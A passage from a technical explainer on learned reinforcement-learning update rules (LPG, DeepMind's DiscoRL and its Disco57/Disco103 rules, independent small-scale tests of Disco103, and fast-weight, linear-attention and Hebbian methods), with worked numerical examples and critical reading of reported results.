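The rule receives neither the observation nor the identity of the chosen action, so the same rule can train an agent that looks up states in a table and has nine actions, or one that processes images and has a different set of actions. The disadvantage is that the rule has no direct information about what a state looks like, so it has to rely mainly on the predictions to treat two states differently before their rewards differ.

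### One update, step by step

The agent changes its weights θ in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇_θ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇_θ D_KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)],

where E is an average over the agent's recent experience and ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The first term is a policy gradient. It makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if π̂ is negative. Oh and colleagues call π̂ a target, but it works as a multiplier, in the place where a human-designed algorithm would put the return or a similar quantity.

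The second term moves the prediction towards its target. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D_KL(y ‖ ŷ) = Σᵢ yᵢ log(yᵢ/ŷᵢ),

measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are equal. The coefficient α_y sets how strongly the agent adjusts its predictions compared with its policy.

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with probability 0.5. It computes these probabilities from two scores called *logits*, and only the difference between the logits matters. The agent takes the first action and the rule outputs π̂ = +1. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for the first logit and −0.5 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first logit rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05, so their difference becomes 0.1. The new probability of the first action is

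1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525.

With π̂ = −1 it would fall to about 0.475, and with π̂ = 0 it would stay at 0.5.

The prediction changes in a similar way. For simplicity, suppose y has only two entries, both 0.5, and the target ŷ is (0.8, 0.2). With the same step size and α_y = 1, the first entry rises to about 0.517. The update moves y only part of the way to the target, and later updates can set a different target.

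This form includes familiar algorithms as special cases. In an actor-critic method, which combines a policy with a value function V, the multiplier is often

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. If y encoded the value of a state, the LSTM could output this difference as π̂ and a bootstrapped value as ŷ. Nothing in LPG's design makes it do so, however, and the outer loop can settle on another rule.

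Meta-training strongly favors some form of bootstrapping, because the rule receives only 20 steps at a time, while many training episodes last for hundreds. A reward that comes after those 20 steps can affect the update only through the prediction at the last state. This requires predictions that already contain information about later rewards and a rule that uses them correctly. At the start of meta-training, neither exists. The outer loop has to improve the predictions and the rule's use of them together, since good predictions have no effect if the rule ignores them, and using meaningless ones makes the policy worse.

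### The meta-gradient

With η for the parameters of the update rule, the objective is

η* = argmax_η E[G],

where G is the return that an agent earns with its *final* weights, averaged over training environments and starting weights. Unlike the objective of RL², it counts only how well the agent performs at the end, so poor actions during exploration cost nothing in themselves.

The outer loop improves η by computing how a small change in the rule would have changed the agent's later return. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) had used such a *meta-gradient* in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* to tune the discount factor and the amount of bootstrapping of a single agent while it learned. Suppose one update changes the agent's weights from θ to

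θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η),

where τ is the agent's experience and f is the update. The agent then collects new experience with θ′, which gives an estimate J of its performance. By the chain rule,

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη).

The first factor is the effect of the agent's new weights on its later performance, which an ordinary policy gradient can estimate. The second is the effect of the rule on those weights. After several updates, this second factor becomes

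dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + ∂f/∂η,

where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the rule on the latest update. The other term carries forward the effects of earlier updates, which remain in the weights and also influence what the latest update does. Xu and colleagues dropped the expensive part, ∂f/∂θ, while Oh and colleagues backpropagated through the sequence of updates.

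The earlier bandit agent, whose single weight w sets its probability of pulling left, shows how this works. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2. The agent again starts at w = 0 with a step size of 1, but its update rule now has a parameter η and outputs π̂ = ηr. If η = 1 and the agent wins on the left arm, w rises to 0.5. A slightly larger η would have raised w further and increased the expected reward on the next pull by about 0.07 per unit of η. If the agent wins on the right arm, w falls to −0.5, and a larger η would have reduced the expected reward at the same rate. Wins on the left are four times as common, so the average meta-gradient is positive and the outer loop increases η.

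But this happens for every value of η, however large. If only one update counts, the best rule is to commit fully to whichever arm wins first. One in five agents that win on their first pull would then be stuck with the worse arm. An outer loop that optimized over many later updates would account for these agents' later losses and produce a more cautious rule.

LPG faces a milder form of this problem. To backpropagate through a sequence of updates, a computer has to store each update's intermediate results, and those for a whole lifetime would not fit in memory. Oh and colleagues therefore truncated the calculation to K = 5 updates at a time. The agents' lifetimes lasted between 1 million and 30 million steps, or at least several hundred updates. The five-update windows cover the whole lifetime, so the rule is trained on both new and experienced agents, but no meta-gradient connects an early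 update with the return at the end of the lifetime.

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave LPG two extra inputs, the length of the agent's lifetime and the fraction already used, because a good rule should explore for longer when more time remains. They trained this version with truncated meta-gradients and, separately, with evolution strategies that scored each rule by the agent's return after a complete lifetime. The evolved rule kept the policy more random for longer when the agent had a long lifetime. The rule trained with meta-gradients did not consistently adjust to the length of the lifetime, and its agents earned lower returns at every length tested.

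This fits the idea that truncation biases the outer loop toward short-term improvement, although the two training methods also differ in other ways, including how noisy their estimates are. A longer window isn't always better. When Kirsch and colleagues increased the number of policy updates in MetaGenRL's meta-gradient from one to three, results became slightly more variable, and five updates made performance worse. They suggest that the gradients become less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point.

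### Keeping meta-training stable

Oh and colleagues found meta-training very unstable at first, and added four terms to the outer objective. In simplified form, the outer loop maximises

G + β₀H(π) + β₁H(y) − β₂‖π̂‖² − β₃‖ŷ‖²,

where the β coefficients are small positive numbers. H is *entropy*, which is high when a distribution is spread out and low when it puts nearly all its weight on one option. The two entropy terms discourage rules that make the agent's policy or predictions too certain. The last two terms discourage large outputs, which would make the updates too aggressive. These terms affect only the training of the rule. The agent itself has no entropy bonus, and if it keeps exploring it does so because the rule's outputs lead it to.

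Early in training, a randomly initialised rule can still make an agent always choose the same actions, which eventually makes the meta-gradients explode. Oh and colleagues ended a lifetime and started a new one whenever the policy's entropy reached zero. These restarts happened a few times early on and stopped as the rule improved.

Another problem is that different environments need different step sizes. If the agent's step size is too large in one environment and too small in another, the meta-gradient from the first will push the rule towards smaller outputs and that from the second towards larger ones, even if the rule itself is fine. The right step sizes can't be set in advance because they depend on the rule, which keeps changing.

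The solution was a bandit algorithm for each environment, whose arms are combinations of the agent's step size and α_y. At the start of a lifetime, it picks a combination α with probability proportional to

exp[(R(α) + ρ/√N(α))/τ],

where R is the average final return over the last ten lifetimes with that combination and N is the number of lifetimes so far. The constant ρ = 0.2 sets the bonus for rarely tried combinations, and τ = 0.1 sets how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. If two combinations have equal counts and average returns of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, it picks the better one about seven times as often.

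The bandit runs only during meta-training, since it needs many lifetimes in the same environment. In a new environment, a researcher still has to choose the step size and α_y by hand, as with any other reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Fifteen toy environments

The meta-training distribution had three domains with five variants each.

| Domain | Task | What varies between the five variants |
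|---|---|---|
| Tabular grid worlds | Collect objects worth +1 and avoid those worth −1; object locations stay fixed for a lifetime | Grid size, objects, and episode length from 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Random grid worlds | The same, but object locations change every episode | Grid size, objects, and episode length from 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Delayed chains | The first of a series of two-way choices decides whether the final reward is +1 or −1 | Chains of up to 30 or 50 steps, with or without random rewards on the way; one variant adds 20 irrelevant bits to the observation |

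In most of the tabular grid worlds and chains, the agent was a table with separate entries for every state. The random grid worlds have too many states for a table, so the agent there was a neural network. Oh and colleagues ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, for about ten billion steps in total. This took roughly 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, a specialised chip for machine learning.

Oh and colleagues compared LPG with *advantage actor-critic*, or A2C, a standard algorithm that uses a learned value function to judge actions. New agents trained with LPG outperformed those trained with A2C in most of the 15 environments. They also used A2C in the outer loop, with a value function that made the meta-gradient less noisy and that LPG never received. As with RL², the learned algorithm could therefore be better on its training tasks than the algorithm that produced it. But the comparison gives LPG a large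 advantage, since it had been fitted to these same environments and A2C had not. The result shows that LPG can specialise, but not how good it is as a general algorithm.

The comparison with LPG-V tests how much the predictions matter. LPG-V also has a meta-learned policy update, but it uses a value function trained by TD(λ), a human-designed bootstrapping method that averages over targets with different numbers of observed rewards. LPG-V was easier to train and remained stable without the extra terms in the objective, but the resulting rule performed much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C.

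Oh and colleagues conclude that discovering what to predict is the key to LPG's performance. The result supports this, but the two versions differ in the size of their predictions as well as in whether humans defined them. A value function gives one number for each state, while y has 30, so some of LPG's advantage could come from predictions that can hold more information. Testing a version with several human-defined predictions, such as values at different discount factors, would help to separate the two explanations.

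Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Training tended to be very unstable without the constraint that the 30 numbers form a distribution, the entropy term for y, the penalties on large outputs or the tuning of step sizes. The outer loop therefore relied heavily on these design choices to discover its bootstrapping rule.

### What the predictions come to mean

To study the predictions separately from the policy, Oh and colleagues fixed a near-optimal policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only y. Some of the 30 numbers became large near objects with positive rewards, and then these values spread to neighbouring squares. Estimates spread the same way under ordinary bootstrapping, as in the corridor example.

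They next measured how much information about true values the predictions contain. They used LPG to produce predictions with a discount factor of 0.995 in many grid worlds, then trained a small network to estimate each state's true value from its 30-number prediction. On new grid worlds, these estimates were almost as accurate as those from a value function trained by TD(λ).

The predictions also contained information about values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, that a value function for γ = 0.995 lacks. Such a function assigns about 0.95 both to a state ten steps from a reward of 1 and to a state 148 steps from a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the first state is worth about 0.35 and the second almost nothing. LPG's predictions preserved much of this difference, although its designers did not require them to encode values at several time scales.

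Finding this information in y doesn't prove that the rule uses it. The same problem came up with RL², where researchers could recover win and loss counts even from untrained networks. A network that estimates values from 30 numbers also has more information than one given a single number.

The length of the tasks is better evidence that LPG bootstraps. In a 50-step chain, the first action and the reward it determines never appear in the same 20-step stretch of experience, so if the rule ignored y, the update for the first action could not depend on that reward. To learn such a chain reliably, an agent has to pass information about the reward back through the predictions over several updates. LPG's strong results in environments with long episodes, together with the visible spread of the predictions, are good evidence that it does this.

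Oh and colleagues also tested whether LPG's predictions converge. TD learning provably converges to the true values in simple tabular problems, but LPG has no such guarantee. The outer loop rewards only better policies, so in principle it could produce a rule whose predictions cycle or grow less consistent. Two agents with different random initial predictions followed the same fixed policy, and LPG brought their predictions to almost the same values, on average over 128 grid worlds. Each state therefore had a stable prediction that did not depend on the agent's initial predictions, at least in this kind of environment and with a fixed policy.

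### From grid worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games. The agents were new networks that learned each game from its images, and only the frozen update rule carried over from the toy environments.

Agents trained with LPG finished above human level on 14 Atari games, a striking result for a rule trained only on small grids and chains. It is easier to understand because the rule never receives the game's images. Its inputs are sequences of rewards, episode endings, action probabilities and predictions, as in training, although their patterns may be very different in Atari.

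LPG still performed worse than A2C overall. It did better on a few games, such as *Tutankham*, but it learned slowly on *Breakout* and settled too early on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*. Oh and colleagues interpret the wins as a sign that LPG is specialised for certain kinds of problem, rather than simply a weaker version of A2C. The wins are consistent with that, but each learning curve averages only three runs, and even a weaker algorithm will usually do better on a few of 57 games.

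The rule's transfer to Atari involved some human help. Oh and colleagues chose the best rule and its settings by their performance on *Breakout* and *Boxing*, so Atari was not an entirely independent test. They also added a hand-designed component, which slightly improved the results. The agent learned a function f(s) that estimates the average π̂ in each state, and used π̂ − f(s) as the multiplier for its policy update, much as a simple policy gradient subtracts the expected reward.

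More training environments led to better results on Atari, and the delayed chains helped in particular. Oh and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger or better chosen set could produce a general-purpose algorithm. But they compared only three sets, and Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that these differed in both the number and the kind of tasks, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Jackson and Jiang's method chooses training tasks automatically and outscored LPG on 39 of the 57 games. DeepMind's later DiscoRL replaced the toy environments with a large collection of complex ones.

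## DiscoRL: a learned update rule discovered at scale

DiscoRL is Google DeepMind's successor to LPG. Its outer loop trains the update rule on full-sized video games instead of small grids and chains. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that agents trained with the rule outperform or compete with the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. DeepMind also released the rule, and other researchers have tried it in far smaller tests than DeepMind's, with mixed results.

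### From experience to targets

The rule takes the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets that the outputs should move towards. As in LPG, it receives no observations. *disco-torch*, an unofficial PyTorch port of DeepMind's code, lists what an agent must output in a game with A actions.

| Output | Size | Assigned meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A | How likely the agent is to take each action |
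| y | 600 | None; depends on the state |
| z | 600 for each action | None; depends on the state and the action |
| q | 601 for each action | Expected return after taking the action |
| Next policy | A for each action | The agent's own policy one step later |

The outer loop discovers what y and z should predict, as it did with LPG's 30 numbers. But q is an ordinary value function, and the agent learns it with Retrace, a human-designed bootstrapping method. The rule's inputs include *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. LPG had removed the value function, so DiscoRL combines two designs that the LPG experiments had compared as alternatives. In *disco-torch* the loss for q carries no meta-gradient, so the outer loop can learn how to use the values but doesn't change the human-designed method for learning them.

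Returns differ enormously between games, and Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes how q copes with this. The agent spreads probability over 601 points from −300 to 300, and the code first compresses each return x to

f(x) = sgn(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x.

For example, a return of 1,000 becomes about 31.64, so the target puts a weight of 0.36 on point 31 and 0.64 on point 32. The agent can recover the original return by applying the inverse of f to the weighted average of the two points.

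The rule is a neural network with 754,778 parameters, according to an earlier release of *disco-torch*. Small networks first compress y and z to one number each and summarise the information about each action. An LSTM then processes the time steps, again from last to first, with 27 numbers per step compared with six in LPG. The final layers produce the targets for y, z and the policy. A second recurrent network adjusts the LSTM and keeps its state throughout the agent's lifetime, which gives the rule its own memory.

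The layers that handle actions apply the same weights to every action and also take the average over all actions as input. One rule can therefore train agents with three actions or eighteen.

DiscoRL's policy target works differently from LPG's multiplier. Suppose an agent has three equally likely actions and takes the first. A positive multiplier in LPG makes the first action more likely and the other two equally less likely. DiscoRL's rule can output a target such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which also makes the second action more likely, although the agent didn't take it. The predictions in z and q cover every action, so they give the rule some information about the actions the agent didn't take. The agent then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the target, and the update shrinks to zero as the two become equal.

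### A population of agents

Discovery starts with a random rule. A large population of agents learns with this same rule, each in its own environment. As in LPG, the outer loop improves the rule with a meta-gradient through the agents' updates. Every agent contributes to this meta-gradient, so a change that helps in only one game can be outweighed by the contributions from the others.

The system built by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues could run hundreds of agents in parallel. The main difficulty is again the memory the meta-gradient needs. The system stores some intermediate results of the agents' updates and recomputes others when it needs them, which saves memory but requires more computation. It also moves some data off the processor in advance.

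*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives the agents' lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Disco57, the first of two rules that DeepMind discovered this way, reached its best reported performance after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or 34.2 billion in total. Per game, that is only three of the longest lifetimes or thirty of the shortest, so the variety in the rule's training came more from different games than from many agents learning the same one.

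The second rule, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, or 122,880 core-hours. That is about 320 times as many as LPG needed, if we treat the cores in the two experiments as equal. Much of the computation went into agents that learn from images, which take far more computation to train than tables for small grid worlds.

### Using the frozen rule

*disco-torch* demonstrates the frozen rule by training a new agent on Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The agent plays two copies of the game for 29 steps each and stores the results in a *replay buffer*, which keeps past experience for later updates. It then draws a batch of 64 stored sequences, the rule computes their targets, and the agent takes one gradient step towards those targets before playing again.

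The agent catches 12% of the balls after 50 updates, 18% after 250, 95% after 350 and 100% after 400. At 58 game steps per update, the 400 updates take 23,200 steps. This stage requires no meta-gradient, so training an agent takes about as much compute as it would with a human-designed rule of similar size.

The agent doesn't have to play games. The earlier release of *disco-torch* includes a small transformer that learns, from rewards alone, to write sequences of rising digits. Its reported success rate of 86% is probably the share of neighbouring pairs that rise, rather than the share of whole sequences. The example given, 0, 1, 5, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9, is not a rising sequence, but six of its seven steps rise, which is 86%.

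As with LPG, a researcher still has to choose the agent's learning rate, its network, and how much past experience it reuses.

### Disco57 and Disco103

The two rules differ in their meta-training distributions, and therefore in which benchmarks test generalisation.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Held-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
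| Disco103 | The same 57 Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30 has 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game with many rules, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

A strong score on ProcGen is evidence that Disco57 generalises, because no agent played ProcGen during its discovery. The outer loop did fit Disco103 to ProcGen, so its score there shows only how well new agents learn in environments used for discovery. LPG's comparison with A2C on its own 15 training environments had the same limitation. Only the last three benchmarks are new to both Disco57 and Disco103.

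Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that the rule performs well in held-out environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in discovery. They also report that the rule improves when discovery uses more environments, more varied and complex ones, and more experience. Comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't separate the effect of the number of environments from that of their variety, because Disco103's training set is both larger and more varied.

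Google DeepMind's public code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), contains the weights of Disco103 and programs for training new agents or discovering new rules. Its only environments are two versions of Catch. Outside researchers can test Disco103 at modest cost, but to repeat its discovery they would have to assemble the 103 environments and pay for the computation.

### GREMLIN and the small-network test

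Gaspard used the DiscoRL procedure to discover a new rule, GREMLIN, from sixteen games generated by random neural networks. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network determines the next state from the current one, the agent's action and, in some games, noise. The reward is

r = −½·1[a ≠ π(s)] + ½f(s′),

where the first term is a penalty for departing from a fixed random strategy π, and f is another random network that scores the next state between −1 and 1. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm learned to outperform simple action patterns.

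Discovery took 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57. Gaspard then trained new agents on the sixteen games, on four other generated games and on six designed by humans. GREMLIN gave better average results than the untrained rule on all 26. This is independent evidence that the discovery procedure can produce a working rule from relatively little experience, although it comes from a single discovery run.

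The comparison on the six human-designed tasks also included Disco103 and DQN. DQN is a standard algorithm that estimates the return for each action by bootstrapping and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five agents' scores after 4 million steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, scores closer to zero are better.

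| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 ± 1.0 | −227.1 ± 152.7 | −97.2 ± 3.4 | −82.5 ± 2.9 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 ± 10.8 | 47.4 ± 22.6 | 93.7 ± 24.7 | 188.2 ± 73.9 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 ± 6.5 | 178.1 ± 138.7 | 219.8 ± 56.9 | 297.1 ± 45.7 |
| Qbert | 160.8 ± 10.3 | 281.9 ± 133.1 | 873.6 ± 466.5 | 409.0 ± 115.6 |
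| Seaquest | 74.9 ± 3.4 | 189.5 ± 26.3 | 440.5 ± 93.9 | 388.5 ± 185.1 |

DQN leads on four tasks and Disco103 on two. The Seaquest result is close to a tie, since the difference is smaller than the variation between agents and the best single agent used DQN. On Breakout, Disco103 barely improves on an untrained rule, even though all four Atari games in the table belong to the set on which DeepMind discovered Disco103.

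But the agents in this test learned under very different conditions from DeepMind's. They had small networks with two layers of 64 units and received the 128 bytes of the console's memory, whereas DeepMind's agents used large convolutional networks to learn from images. They also made only four million decisions, a small fraction of the 200 million steps in DeepMind's Atari evaluation. Some agents were still improving when training ended. For example, Disco103's mean score on Qbert rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 at the end.

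The final evaluation also favoured DQN. Its agents always chose the action with the highest estimated value, while agents trained with the learned rules sampled from their policies and so sometimes took less probable actions. With only five agents per task, the test shows that Disco103 doesn't outperform DQN in every setting, but not which is better at the scale DeepMind used.

### Other small tests with one agent

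Luo compared Disco103 with several standard algorithms on small tasks and also found no consistent ranking. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94, where 1 is the best possible, and DQN scored 0.77. In a tracking task, DQN did better, scoring 0.96 to Disco103's 0.73. In an exploration test where the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103, DQN and A2C all solved most runs up to a depth of 12 and became unreliable beyond it. PPO reached only a depth of 8.

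One of Luo's experiments shows how easily other parts of a learning system can affect such comparisons. Halfway through training on Catch, Luo reversed the effects of the actions. Disco103 then recovered much faster than DQN, and its average score over the rest of training was 0.52 higher. But DQN's replay buffer held 100,000 steps, most of them from before the change, while Disco103's held 28,672. With buffers of equal size, DQN led by 0.09. When Luo emptied DQN's buffer at the moment of the change, DQN's lead grew to 0.32, though this version relied on outside knowledge of when the change occurred. Most of Disco103's apparent advantage in adapting therefore came from its smaller buffer, which discarded old data sooner.

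Luo also trained 30 agents on the Atari game Pong with Disco103, and all of them stayed close to the worst possible score. In a check after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros. Such an agent can't tell images apart, so better targets would help little. The network or its settings may have caused the failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Disco103 can train a working Atari agent.

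### Learning alongside a partner

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applies Disco103 to a setting it was not trained on, where an agent has a teammate that is also learning. Unlike the environments used for discovery, the teammate adapts to the agent, so the team's score may rise because the agent has improved, because its partner has, or because the two have developed habits that work only together.

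To separate these possibilities, Luo and Li saved both players before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let J(F, P) be the average return when agent F plays with partner P, with 0 for the version before training and T for the version after. The team's improvement is

J(F_T, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀) = [J(F_T, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀)] + [J(F₀, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀)] + S.

The first bracket measures what the trained agent adds with its old partner, and the second measures what the trained partner adds with the old agent. S is the remainder, including habits specific to the pair. Luo and Li also tested the agent with ten other partners it had never encountered.

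In a navigation task where each player has to reach its own goal, training with Disco103 raised a team's return by 1.066. But when the trained agent played with its old partner, the return was 0.119 lower than with the untrained agent. With the ten unfamiliar partners, the return changed by −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agent had gained no skill that transferred to another team, and the whole improvement came from its partner and from what the two did together.

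This result comes from a short run of about 131,000 steps. After eight times as much training, Disco103's return with unfamiliar partners had risen by 1.383, slightly more than the 1.249 gain for MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. But the return also rewards players for moving closer to their goals. With unfamiliar partners, both players reached their goals in 46% of episodes under Disco103, compared with 95% under MAPPO.

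Team scores can mislead in the same way with human-designed algorithms. In a task where two players fly in formation and one shields the other from the wind, MAPPO's team improved by 1.464, but its agent improved by only 0.254 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103's team improved by 1.448, and its agent improved by 0.799 with unfamiliar partners.

Disco103 was unusually sensitive to how its partner learned. In the same wind task, Luo and Li gave partners equal amounts of training, but some learned from playing with the agent and others from a separate copy of the game. Averaged over the run, Disco103's team return was 0.31 with partners that learned from playing with it and −0.44 with those that learned separately. MAPPO's was about 0.45 with both.

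In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen, MAPPO did much better with the partner it had trained with, while Disco103 did better with unfamiliar ones. The table also includes scores before training and scores for partners without a fixed script, both derived from Luo and Li's figures by simple arithmetic.

| Average return in Overcooked | Disco103 | MAPPO |
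|---|---|---|
| With the partner from training | 2.81 | 18.49 |
| With ten unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.34 | 12.80 |
| With the same ten partners, after training | 9.96 | 2.99 |
| Of these, with two scripted partners | 47.24 | 11.48 |
| Of these, with the other eight partners | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Both agents did worse with unfamiliar partners after training than before. An untrained agent can score well here because the two scripted partners play competently and can deliver soup with little help if nobody gets in their way. These two partners account for nearly all of Disco103's score. With the other eight, MAPPO scores slightly higher than Disco103.

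Luo and Li attribute Disco103's advantage to more flexible behaviour. They found that MAPPO's agents blocked or collided with unfamiliar partners 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103, which supports the idea that MAPPO learned rigid routes through the kitchen. But Disco103 scored low with its own partner, so its agents may instead have learned less and had fewer habits that could interfere with a new partner. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing agents that score equally well with their own partners would be more informative.

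Luo and Li also continued the outer loop on cooperative tasks to see whether the rule could adapt to partners. A short period of additional training produced no clear benefit in navigation or Overcooked. Longer training changed the rule's weights considerably, but Luo and Li had not yet tested the resulting rules on a large scale.

### What small tests can establish

These preprints provide good evidence against the idea that Disco103 can replace a human-designed rule in any learning system without further adjustment. When Luo and Li applied the rule to three simple multi-agent tasks with eight runs each, MAPPO had a higher average return in all 24 comparisons. Disco103 can train small networks on unfamiliar tasks, but a researcher can't assume that it will beat DQN or MAPPO on them.

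DeepMind's central claims are about large agents, long training, and what happens to the rule when the outer loop receives more environments. None of the preprints tests these conditions. Oh et al. claim that the rule generalises to agents larger than those used in discovery, so poor results with much smaller agents do not contradict this claim. DeepMind makes no claims about multi-agent games.

The comparisons also involve whole learning systems, because Disco103 and its rivals differ in network structure, use of past experience and learning rate as well as in the update rule. The replay experiment shows that one such difference can reverse a result. A stronger independent test would train image-based agents for 200 million steps on Crafter or NetHack, with Disco103 and a carefully tuned rival using the same network and data. This would need far less computation than rediscovering the rule,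 since its weights are already public.

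## Cases that belong to both routes

RL² and Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) are easy to tell apart because RL² changes a hidden vector and LPG changes an agent's weights. Other systems are harder to classify because their hidden state is itself a set of connection weights.

The simplest criterion is which numbers change during a task. Another is whether a researcher can detach the learning rule and apply it to a different agent, which is possible with LPG's rule but not with RL²'s recurrent weights. A third is how quickly the changes occur and how long they last. RL²'s hidden vector lasts only until the next task, whereas an LPG agent's weights change more slowly and persist until someone overwrites them.

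The three criteria are separate distinctions, though they can look like one because RL² and LPG differ on all three. The systems between them match RL² on some criteria and LPG on others.

### Fast weights

*Fast weights* are connection strengths that change with the input, as activations do. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea to the 1980s. They credit Schmidhuber's own networks of the early 1990s with being the first to learn, by gradient descent, how to change such weights. In these systems, a *slow network* reads each input and changes the weights of a second, *fast network*. The slow network's weights are learned in training and stay fixed afterward, while the fast weights serve as short-term memory.

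To set every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix directly, the slow network would need a million outputs. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes that this is generally impractical. An *outer product* needs only two vectors, a key k and a value v, or 2,000 numbers in this case:

W ← W + v ⊗ k.

The entry of v ⊗ k in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. The fast network reads the memory by multiplying W by a query vector q, which gives the output y = Wq.

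The two-armed bandit shows what such a matrix can hold. Let the key be (1, 0) for a pull of the left arm and (0, 1) for a pull of the right arm. Let the value be (1, 0) for a win and (0, 1) for a loss. If W starts at zero, three wins and one loss on the left arm make it [3 0; 1 0], with a semicolon between the rows. A win on the right arm then gives

[3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [3 1; 1 0].

The top row counts wins and the bottom row counts losses, with one column for each arm. An ideal learner has to remember these four counts. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), the left arm's three wins and one loss.

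We can call W the hidden state of a recurrent network, because its entries change after every pull, contain everything the agent has learned about the task, and return to zero when a new task begins. But W is also the weight matrix of a small linear network that takes an arm's code as input and outputs that arm's record. Additions to W therefore count as learning in activations or as weight changes, depending on whether we call W a hidden state or a weight matrix.

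### Linear attention

The agent could also keep a list of past keys and values and never compute W. Since W is a sum of outer products, the output is

y = Wq = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q).

For the query (1, 0), the product kⱼ · q is 1 for each of the four left pulls and 0 for the right pull, so the sum again includes only the left pulls' three wins and one loss.

This is close to what a transformer does. Its attention layers compare a query with every stored key, use softmax to turn the similarities into weights, and return a weighted average of the values. Schlag and colleagues show that without the softmax, attention is exactly a fast-weight update. *Linear attention* replaces the softmax with a simpler function that can also be written as a fast-weight update, apart from a normalising factor, so the network can store a matrix of fixed size instead of a growing list of keys and values.

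The fixed size limits what the matrix can hold. With two-dimensional keys, only two arms can have keys that don't overlap. If a third arm has the key (0.6, 0.8), a win on it adds 0.6 to the left arm's count of wins. In general, a memory with d-dimensional keys can keep at most d associations fully separate.

Schlag and colleagues therefore replace the simple addition with a version of the *delta rule*, which corrects the existing entry:

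W ← W + β(v − Wk) ⊗ k.

Here Wk is the value that the memory currently returns for k, and β is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.5 and the left arm gives a win, a win, a loss and a win. Its column in W becomes (0.69, 0.25), an average that favours recent results, instead of the counts (3, 1). The slow network computes β from each input, so it can learn how much to change the memory each time. Wang and colleagues had found an adjustable learning rate by fitting a recurrent network's behaviour, whereas this design includes one explicitly.

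Both versions change numbers that we can call weights, but neither provides a rule that can be separated from its network, as LPG's can. The slow matrices that produce the keys, values and queries belong to one network and help determine its outputs. Without decay, the changes last until the sequence ends.

### Hebbian plasticity

Hebb's rule, an idea from neuroscience, strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. In its basic form the change in a connection is proportional to the activity at one end times the activity at the other. For a whole layer this is an outer product again, with the layer's own output in place of a value chosen by the slow network. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, therefore class linear attention among networks with Hebbian-like rules. They also include a factor that makes old associations fade:

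W ← αW + c(v ⊗ k),

where c is a step size. With α = 0.9, the contribution of one pull of the bandit falls to 35% after ten further pulls. This would be a disadvantage if the payout probabilities stayed fixed, but it could help if they changed.

Older associative memories used Hebbian rules to connect patterns that their designers supplied. According to Schlag and colleagues, fast-weight networks improved on this by learning which patterns to connect. They list the plastic networks that Miconi and colleagues published in 2018 among later versions of this idea.

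Whether a Hebbian rule is detachable depends on what the outer loop trains. If it trains a few coefficients that every connection shares, a researcher can apply the rule to a network of any size. If it trains separate coefficients for each connection, the rule fits only networks with the same connections. Both designs change the same weights at the same speed. A plain Hebbian rule has no reward term, so a reinforcement-learning agent must either receive the reward as an input or use a rule that includes it as an extra factor.

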